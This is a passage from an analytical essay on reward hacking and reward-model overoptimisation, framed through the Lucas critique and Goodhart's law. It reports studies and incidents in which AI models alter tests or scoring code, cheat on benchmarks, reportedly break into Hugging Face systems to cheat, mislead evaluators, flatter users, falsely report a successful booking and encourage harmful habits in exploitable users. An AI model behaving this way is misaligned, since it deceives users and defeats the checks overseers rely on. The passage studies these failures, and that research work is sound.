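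The exact solution to the KL-penalised problem works in the same way. It multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. If the score r depends only on f, answers to the same prompt with the same f keep their relative odds. With r = 0.8f and β = 0.5, average f rises to 2 and average q rises to 1.6, matching the average score. Padding every answer by 2 would give the same average score, but the KL divergence would be 8 instead of 1.6. At β = 0.5, the penalty would be 4 and the gain in score only 1.6, so the exact solution would avoid such padding.

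But real training only approximates the exact solution. It adjusts parameters that affect all outputs at once, and making every answer longer is probably much easier than making each one more accurate. Pooling comparisons across prompts would cause problems even if training reached the exact solution. If the reference policy never answers a certain question correctly, its answers to that question differ only in n. The score still rises with f, so on that question the exact solution only adds padding.

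The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!..." among the visible signs of over-optimised models. A policy can start any answer, good or bad, with such a phrase, which is roughly what "padding" means in the example.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) provides more direct evidence from a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A smartphone app recorded how they used their phones, and these records could predict characteristics such as income. The researchers offered some participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners, and varied how much participants knew about the rule behind the guess. Revealing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard methods by 23% on average, but by only about 8% for a method that took into account how hard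 each behaviour was to fake. Outgoing calls and texts, for example, were easier to manipulate than incoming ones.

Training a language model against a score has a similar effect to the 1,000-shilling payment, and the KL penalty is a rough counterpart of the difficulty of faking. The experiment shows that a predictive relation can weaken considerably once the thing being scored responds to the score, but it doesn't measure how much a given amount of training would weaken a reward model.

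### If the reward model takes in the whole text

There is a serious objection to the second premise. A modern reward model takes the whole text as input, including any padding, rather than a single feature. If an evaluator always gives the same text the same verdict, the expected judgement of that text does not depend on which policy wrote it or how often the policy writes such texts. Optimisation then changes how often each text appears without changing the verdict it would receive.

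Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University on why data-mining projects fail, covariate shift is not a problem if the estimate of that relation is very accurate. Björkegren and colleagues draw the same distinction, but in their setting manipulation changes the relation itself. If the objection is right, a reward model is an imperfect estimate of a stable relation, not a reduced-form relation in the relevant sense, and only errors of fit remain.

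Some theoretical work on overoptimisation takes this view. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) considers a policy that chooses among a finite number of options, each with a true reward. The usual estimate converges to the true rewards as the data grow, so overoptimisation comes from having too few comparisons. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes the problem to distribution shift and uncertainty about the reward, which together let training favour responses that the reward model scores highly but people like less. Its algorithm looks for a policy that does well even against an adversarially chosen reward model. Both papers assume a fixed, correct reward function.

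The objection succeeds for some judgements. Whether a poem rhymes, or a summary stays under 100 words, depends only on the text, and a capable reward model with enough data should judge it correctly whichever policy produced the text. But the second premise can still be true in at least three ways.

The correct reward can depend on facts that the text does not reveal. Suppose a coding assistant finishes a task with the message "All tests pass". The reference policy usually writes this only after running the tests, and evaluators who rerun them find that the message is true 95% of the time. If the reward model's only input is the message, its best estimate of the probability that the message is true is 0.95. Optimisation then produces a policy that ends every task with this message. If the tests really pass on 60% of tasks, the correct estimate falls to 0.6, although the message is identical.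 Neither more data from the reference policy nor a larger reward model would help, because the input does not show whether the tests passed.

This applies to fewer cases than one might think. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true no matter who writes it, and whether a self-contained program has a bug depends only on its code. A reward model with enough knowledge and computing power can work out this kind of quality from the text itself.

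A reward model converts a text into an internal summary and computes the score from that, so a correct program and a subtly broken one with the same summary must get the same score. Suppose that nine in ten of the reference policy's programs with a certain summary are correct. With a correct program worth 1 and a broken one worth 0, the best score for that summary is 0.9. If only one in ten of the optimised policy's programs with that summary are correct, the best score is 0.1.

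More comparisons from the reference policy would not remove this error, since they would only confirm the 0.9. One could still call it an error of fit, because a better model might separate the two programs. Researchers can test whether real reward models confuse style with substance in this way. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark with pairs designed to show whether a reward model favours features such as length and markdown formatting over content.

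A formula that is too simple has the same effect even when nothing is hidden. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, most models are local approximations, and the best approximation changes with the inputs. Suppose evaluators' judgement of an answer is L − 0.1L², where L is its length in hundreds of words, so they prefer longer answers up to 500 words and shorter ones after that. If the lengths are spread evenly around an average of 200 words, the best straight line has a slope of 0.6 for each extra hundred words. Around an average of 700 words, the slope is −0.4. The evaluators' taste is the same in both cases, and length is easy to observe. Neural networks are much more flexible than straight lines, so this matters less for them, but it probably still matters for kinds of output that were rare in training.

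**Evaluators whose rules of thumb adapt.** Suppose the evaluators in the padding example are in a hurry and, instead of looking everything up, judge by appearances like the baker, giving each answer 0.8f. This is a fixed function of the text, so the objection applies, and the reward model still predicts their judgement perfectly after the policy starts padding. The judgement and the score are now both 1.6 too high. If the evaluators notice the padding and begin to discount thorough-looking answers, their rule becomes 0.8(f − 2), and the reward model is wrong about their judgement as well. They now judge the same text differently because of what they have learned from other texts. This version is closest to the Lucas critique, because people are revising an inference in response to a new regime.

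The argument is therefore weak when evaluators judge properties that anyone can see in the text, and strong when they judge claims about what an AI system did unobserved. Most judgements of helpfulness probably fall between these cases, where how much of the problem would remain with a better reward model is an empirical question.

### Published versions of the comparison

Several authors have connected the Lucas critique with machine learning or AI alignment, though most do not make the full argument above. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the critique in a footnote, as one of several ideas closely related to Goodhart's law. They add that their own categories do not match the original discussions of any of these ideas. One of their categories, metric manipulation, describes padding quite well, because it covers interventions that set the metric without affecting the goal.

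In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite Lucas as a reason for comparing AI systems with people through structural models. They took 4,307 respondents to an American time-use survey and asked five language models to allocate the time of people with similar characteristics. They then fitted the same utility function to both sets of choices, with the 24-hour day as a constraint, and compared the weights. Claude 3.7's weights were closest to the human ones and Qwen 2.5's were furthest away.

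Qi and colleagues tested whether their estimates were stable by altering the mix of characteristics in the data. When they changed the racial mix, the structural estimates moved by about 15% and those from an ordinary regression by about 75%. For a change in earnings, the figures were 2.5% and 4.3%. This is encouraging for structural models, but it is a milder test than the one Lucas had in mind. Changing who is in the sample does not change the rules people face, so the result mostly shows that the regression was a poor local approximation. Qi and colleagues describe invariance as "an empirical property rather than a guarantee". They also study choices made by language models, and do not examine a reward model or optimise anything against their estimates.

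Rawat's survey deals more directly with reward models. He says that optimising for learned preferences is not welfare analysis, meaning an assessment of how well off people are, unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation. One main reason is that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of output that people compared. The other is that many different rewards can explain the same choices. This argument concerns what the data can determine, not whether a reward estimated correctly for one policy would become incorrect for another, as happens with padding. Rawat's practical conclusion is fairly mild, since he accepts that the method can produce useful policies.

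Reward models would seem to count as structural under a different definition. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes reduced-form work as summarising behaviour without trying to infer preferences, and compares it to imitation learning, in which a system copies what people do. Structural work infers the preferences behind the behaviour, which is what a reward model attempts to do. But inferring preferences is not enough if the inferred preference is for a visible feature that people value only as a sign of something else. The formula 0.8f, for example, correctly estimates how much evaluators like the reference policy's answers, but it still fails when the policy pads its answers.

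Research on performative prediction, which studies predictions that change what they predict, comes closer to the mechanism. For example, a navigation app can send so many drivers down the quickest road that the road becomes slow. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) says that its problem "lies at the heart of the famous Lucas critique". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that this can happen without anyone deliberately manipulating a measure. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), earlier work in economics allowed only the outcome to respond to a forecast, whereas in machine learning the features can respond as well. With reward models, mainly the features respond, because training changes the outputs being scored.

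The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) interprets Lucas as making a point about knowledge, namely that acting on a model can disrupt the facts it was derived from, however sophisticated the model is.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a rival analogy from economics. They start from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's theory of workers who have several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. Under five assumptions, including limited resources and an evaluation that cannot cover everything, they prove that an optimised AI agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that the evaluation misses. This result does not require anyone to infer q from f. It also implies a different effect on quality. In the padding example, average quality stays at 0 because looking thorough takes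 nothing away from being accurate. If both drew on the same limited effort, padding would make the answers worse, and correcting the slope would restore them only if it also changed where the effort goes.

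## Failure when human judgement stays fixed: error, selection and extrapolation

The Lucas critique is about people who change their behaviour, but in the padding example a reward model failed while every evaluator judged exactly as before. The numbers in that example were invented. Measuring this kind of failure in real reward models requires a judge whose verdicts never change, however strange the outputs become, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built such a judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

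### An experiment with an unchanging judge

Their judge was itself a reward model, with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They defined its score as the true value for the experiment. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the scores from both that model and the gold model.

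They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Best-of-n involves no further training, but it still moves the outputs away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which increases with n.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted well:

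Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The reference policy scores zero by convention. α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly they wear off. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, then fall back to zero at d = 5. The best-of-n curve always returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, and the reinforcement-learning curve does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be quite right near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

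Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. It then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

Larger reward models did better. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a single α could be used for every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

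The experiment leaves out any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. Leo Gao wrote in an online post that this gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective. The curves therefore measure only the harm from replacing a fixed judge with an imperfect copy.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

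Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

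So there is little point in letting K grow much beyond log M. When data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores when the labels contained no noise. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

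In their theory, the reward model gives each answer its expected true value in light of the comparisons, so an answer that nobody has compared with anything gets an average score. For such a reward model, the average true value of any policy's answers equals their average score. Further optimisation eventually stops improving the answers, but it doesn't make them worse. For the gold score to fall, as Gao and colleagues observed, the reward model must therefore have given scores that were too high to the kinds of answer that optimisation favoured, which a shortage of data alone doesn't explain.

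### Selecting for error

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which help explain how scores become too high. The simplest, which they call regressional, arises whenever a score equals true value plus error. Picking the highest score then selects partly for high true value and partly for large positive error.

For example, suppose true value and error are independent, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They contribute equally to the variance of the score, so on average half of any high score is error.

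| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The shortfall keeps growing, but so does true value. Halving every score would remove the shortfall without changing which answer scores highest. Gao and colleagues note that if this were the only mechanism, the gold score could never fall as the reward model's score rose. It did fall, so either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism was also involved.

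### Heavy-tailed errors

The table assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A heavy-tailed distribution produces many more extreme values, because the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1, while true value is normally distributed as before. The average true value is about 1.1 among answers that score above 4, but only 0.3 among those above 10 and 0.15 among those above 20. Very high scores are now nearly always due to a large error, so stricter selection eventually yields answers of ordinary quality.

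Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not always prevent this. In the same example, the reference policy produces answers scoring above 1,000 about once in a billion attempts. A new policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Another policy could produce answers scoring above a million once in every 100,000 attempts and achieve a similar gain with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. True value hardly changes in either case. If scores were normally distributed with a variance of 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 could raise their average by at most 0.55.

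Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises average true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense also found no extreme scores. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual explanation for overoptimisation, though they could be for other reward models. However, Kwa and colleagues think that the error is not independent of true value in practice, in which case light tails alone do not guarantee any gain in true value.

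### Extrapolation, broken links and gaming

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to a second variant, extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. As in the earlier example, a preference learned from answers of ordinary length can be wrong for much longer ones. Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce needlessly long answers in other experiments. On this interpretation, β falls as reward models grow because larger ones extrapolate better.

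Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this. In one, the relation is the same everywhere but the fitted formula is too simple, as with answer length. In the other, the relation itself changes at the extremes. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so a perfect formula for low altitudes would still fail higher up.

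Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a measure, or on something connected to it, and so breaks its link with the goal. Padding is one example. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI that is probably another. The company trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and the reward model happened to score outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable outputs that did not. Models trained against it began to mention goblins, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to train further models, which strengthened the habit.

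Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The usual example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. Gao and colleagues thought that the models in their experiment were not capable enough for this kind of failure.

True value can also fall when the score contains no error and nobody responds to it. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers someone who values both happiness, x, and beauty, y, but measures only x. True value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. Starting from x = y = 3, spare resources let x rise to 3.58 without reducing y, and true value rises from 6 to 6.58. Any further increase in x requires reducing y. When y reaches 0, x and true value are both 4.25. Leaving beauty out of the score is enough to produce a curve much like the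 ones Gao and colleagues found.

Neth uses this to qualify an earlier theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which shows that full optimisation drives every unmeasured quantity to its minimum. Driving those quantities to their minimum is not always harmful overall. Someone who started from x = y = 2 would also end with a true value of 4.25, slightly better than the 4 they started with.

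### Which of these are the Lucas critique

The cases differ first in whether the relation between the visible output and true value changes or the reward model only estimated it badly. Where the relation does change, they differ in whether it changes because someone has revised their behaviour in response to a new rule.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on error | High scores are partly luck | Estimation error |
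| Extrapolation from too simple a formula | The formula fits badly where data are scarce | Estimation error |
| Extrapolation into a different regime | The relation is different at the extremes | Estimation error if the output reveals the regime, otherwise a non-invariant relation |
| Broken causal link | Optimisation changes a sign of quality without changing quality | Non-invariant relation |
| Gaming by another agent | The agent acts to exploit the score | The Lucas critique, if the agent acts on what it expects the rule to reward |

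Selection on error does not change the relation between score and true value. In the table of winning answers, a score of 4 meant an expected true value of 2 however many answers there were to choose from. By contrast, when a causal link breaks, the failure is Haavelmo's problem of low autonomy. A reward model that can take in everything relevant about the text might avoid this problem, in which case the failure would again be estimation error.

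On this classification, the experiment by Gao and colleagues is not an example of the Lucas critique. The gold model gives a text the same score whichever policy wrote it, so even the declines in gold score reflect the proxy model's poor approximation of a fixed relation.

One could reasonably object that the policy itself responds to the reward, as a firm changes its behaviour when the government changes a rule. But Lucas's firms respond to a tax credit based on the prices they expect next year, whereas PPO makes outputs more likely if they have scored well, which requires no expectations. The comparison is much closer when a system can work out how its outputs will be graded and plan accordingly, and the clearest examples involve rewards that are not learned.

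### Tests and checkers

For coding and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For code, the program may be a set of unit tests, which run the code on a few inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. This avoids misjudging human preferences, but incorrect code can still pass the tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for a popular coding benchmark and found that, among the 30 leading systems, about one in five of the solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

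This doesn't establish that training against tests makes them less reliable, since the tests may have been equally weak for code from any source. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that distinguished them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". One checker only confirmed that the rule gave the right answer for each train described, so a model could pass by listing the answers (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on). The other checker renamed the trains first, so that such a list would fail but a real rule would still work.

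The researchers trained two identical models, one against each checker. With the weaker checker, answers began partway through training to pass the check more often than they survived the renaming, and the gap kept growing. With the stronger checker, the gap stayed near zero. Passing the weaker check therefore stopped being good evidence of a real rule once training rewarded it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker made mistakes at random, training was slower but ended at about the same level. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and improved less than it should have. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote fake computer output containing arbitrary numbers, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The rate at which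 a checker accepts wrong answers therefore depends on the model's answers as well as on the checker, so in Lucas's notation it belongs in θ. Egashira and colleagues found that the rate at the start of training does not predict how badly training will go.

Training against weak tests doesn't always have such effects. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a different set of about a hundred per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the model trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than the other, which could be chance. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward stayed about the same throughout training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. This looks like selection on errors that were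 there from the start. The result may not carry over to larger models or to runs of more than a few hundred steps.

Even a proof checker can only check code against the specification it is given. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned full reward on one problem by returning a helper function accidentally included in the problem, instead of writing the intended algorithm. The checker correctly accepted the code because the specification was too weak to rule out this shortcut.

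Larger models have done things that are harder to describe as selection. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that some had altered the tests or the scoring code. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the tests in coding tasks contradict the instructions, so a system could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set. In another set, stricter wording in the prompt reduced its pass rate from 92% to 1%, so the behaviour depends heavily on how the model interprets its instructions.

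By 2026 this was interfering with measurement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted attempts to cheat. In July, according to Rogero, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Rogero also cites cases in which models reason explicitly about fooling the grader. These models are adjusting their behaviour to what they expect the rule to reward, which is close to what Lucas described, except that he was writing about people.

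### Does Goodhart's law already cover this?

A sceptic could fairly say that selection on error and poor extrapolation don't need the Lucas critique, because ordinary statistics explains both. Goodhart's law already predicts such failures, and its four variants explain how they happen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a single idea to both learned rewards and programmed checkers: they compress complicated human aims into a simple score, and so give very different outputs the same reward. Gao and colleagues also found their curves without using economics.

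But Goodhart's law doesn't indicate which regularities will collapse. Random mistakes in a checker did little lasting harm, while two different trigger words had very different effects. Researchers have something definite to test if they ask the older economic question of what keeps a relation in place and whether a particular intervention will disturb it. The stronger checker for train rules, for example, works because a real rule still holds when the trains are renamed, which makes the rule structural for that class of changes. Helff and colleagues could specify in advance a change that should make no difference, which is much harder to do for a helpful answer or a good essay.

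The same question applies to the overoptimisation curves. They take different forms for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence to reach a similar result, so a curve fitted to one method would give wrong predictions for the other. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

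## Failure when evaluators and users respond to the policy

The gold model in the last section's main experiment was fixed, but people can judge answers differently because the policy has changed. These cases are the closest to Lucas's own. When the policy pads every answer by 2, the hurried evaluators from the padding example might miss the padding or learn to discount it. Users who see padded answers every day might also come to like padding for its own sake.

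| Response | Does the old reward model still predict judgements? | Do judgements still track true value? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators discount the padding | No, its scores are 1.6 too high | Yes, as well as before |
| Evaluators miss the padding | Yes | No, they are 1.6 too high |
| Users come to like padding | No, it underrates how much they like it | It depends on whether their old or new tastes count |

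Evaluators who miss padding are like Lucas's suppliers before they learn that inflation has risen, and evaluators who discount it are like those suppliers afterwards. His examples don't cover changing tastes, because only expectations change in them. A developer who checks only whether the reward model still predicts ratings will see a problem when evaluators do their job well, but will miss the problem when the policy misleads them.

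### Evaluators who miss the trick

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether optimisation makes wrong outputs more convincing to real people. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers knew which outputs were right, and did not tell the evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after training.

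The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built for the task and one built from general chatbot preferences. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

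| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The programs themselves were barely more accurate after training. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some passed every test, and the code was harder to read, so students depended on their tests even more. Passing a few simple tests had been a good sign that a program worked, but it was a worse one under the new policy, and the students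 went on relying on it.

There are serious doubts about how far ordinary training would produce this effect. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the original paper's code cut the passages very short. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the question-answering examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. A policy trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by sounding convincing. When they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

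The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The programming set-up had a milder version of the problem, in which roughly a third of the task descriptions were cut off. So the original numbers are still good evidence that people with limited time can miss the errors that optimisation selects for, but weak evidence about how often a well-built training process would select for them. The rerun suggests that a policy will often earn a high score honestly if it can.

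### What users reward

Unlike paid evaluators, who usually judge answers to someone else's question, users judge answers about their own lives and opinions, which gives the policy more ways to influence their judgement. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

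Before release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update the next day. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

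This episode suggests that people's approval of an answer when they read it can be a poor guide to what they want from a chatbot over weeks. It is weaker evidence that users learned to discount flattery. They may have, but OpenAI did not report whether the same people changed their ratings, and the complaints could have come from people who would have disliked the model from the start.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) comes closer to separating users who are misled from those who find out. The study used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated. Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average where users had acted on the AI's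 advice or judgement in ways that did not reflect their own values. Those conversations often contained signs of regret, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" about a message the AI had drafted.

The ratings are low partly because the classifier used regret as one of its signs. People also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer. Still, we would expect this pattern if ratings fall only when people discover the harm. Severe cases were rare in ordinary use. The most common kind, serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

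*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found, using simulated users, that rare cases can greatly affect what an optimiser learns. The researchers repeatedly retrained a language model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip but did not see that the booking tool had failed. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

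In a therapy setting, most simulated users rewarded sensible advice, while a few rewarded encouragement of harmful habits such as drug use. In some runs these "gameable" users were only 2% of the total, so a thumbs-up was a reasonable sign of good advice for the other 98%. Even then, the model learned to identify the gameable users from the information it had about them, and encouraged harmful habits only in their case. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

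All of these users were simulated by language models, so the experiment cannot show how many real people are gameable. Its broader point is that a reward signal can be accurate for nearly all users and still train a policy to exploit the rest, if the policy can identify them. Paid evaluators are less exposed to this risk because a policy usually has no information about them as individuals.

### When the policy can change what people want

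In the cases so far, a fact could settle whether someone judged well, such as whether the trip was booked. It is less clear that such a fact exists if the policy changes a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a reward function that can change during an interaction, partly because of what the AI does.

In their simplest example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He rates this at −100 the first time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it at +100. If the system counts each rating as Bob gives it, always showing him the theories earns −100 + 100(H − 1) over H steps, which is 0 for two steps, 100 for three and 800 for ten. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore scores higher by converting him. This can happen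 even if the system was not designed to manipulate Bob, because his future ratings are part of the environment that its actions affect.

Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version. Suppose a single action can irreversibly change a person's preferences, and the average reward available afterwards is higher than any available without the change. Then maximising the ratings the person gives at each moment will favour making the change if the horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait, for example, earns immediate clicks but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that optimises only one step ahead will use it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it because distrustful users click less. Users' distrust can therefore restrain a policy, as long as training takes their later reactions into account.

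Another option is to learn Bob's preferences before the system influences him and hold them fixed, much as a reward model trained once would. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the developers collect the data, the system will keep him believing them and steer him back if he later has doubts. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably closer to a third option, scoring by the person's final preferences. Evaluators judge an output after reading it, so if it has changed their preferences, they judge it by the new ones. Under that objective, converting Bob increases the system's reward even with a horizon of one step.

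The paper compares eight objectives, and each either allows influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. The safest one lets the system act only if the result would be at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could have. In Bob's case, this rules out every action.

The difficulty arises partly because the formalism puts beliefs, emotions and tastes into the same variable. If Bob would change his mind on learning that the theories are false, he has been misled and his judgement rests on a factual error. If he would not, someone has to choose which version of Bob's preferences the system should serve, and collecting more ratings cannot settle that choice. A later section discusses whether preferences are generally stable enough to treat as fixed.

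### Predictions that change what they predict

Research on performative prediction describes the same kind of loop without specifying why people respond. Its main device is a map from each model that someone might deploy to the data that would appear after deployment. Ordinary machine learning assumes that every model leads to the same data. Without that assumption, there are two different senses in which a model can be the best one:

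- A model is **stable** if no alternative would fit the data that this model produces any better. Retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.
- A model is **optimal** if it has the lowest error when each alternative is tested on the data that the alternative itself would produce.

For example, suppose a reward model predicts only the share of users who approve of a flattering answer, s. A higher s makes the policy flatter more, and as users get used to this, the share who approve becomes 0.2 + 0.5s. Developers first collect ratings when the policy does not flatter, find that 20% approve, and set s to 0.2. Approval then rises to 30%, so they refit the model and set s to 0.3. Approval rises to 35%, and with continued refitting, s and the approval rate converge to 40%. The model then predicts approval correctly, but the current data do not show that only 20% of users approved before the policy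 began to flatter them.

The optimal point is calculated from the average squared difference between s and each user's verdict, with approval counted as 1 and disapproval as 0. The table adds a second group of users, who initially liked flattery more than the first group did.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share who approve after deployment | 0.2 + 0.5s | 0.4 + 0.5s |
| Stable prediction | 0.4 | 0.8 |
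| Error at the stable prediction | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Optimal prediction | 0 | 1 |
| Share who approve at the optimal prediction | 20% | 90% |
| Error at the optimal prediction | 0.20 | 0.10 |

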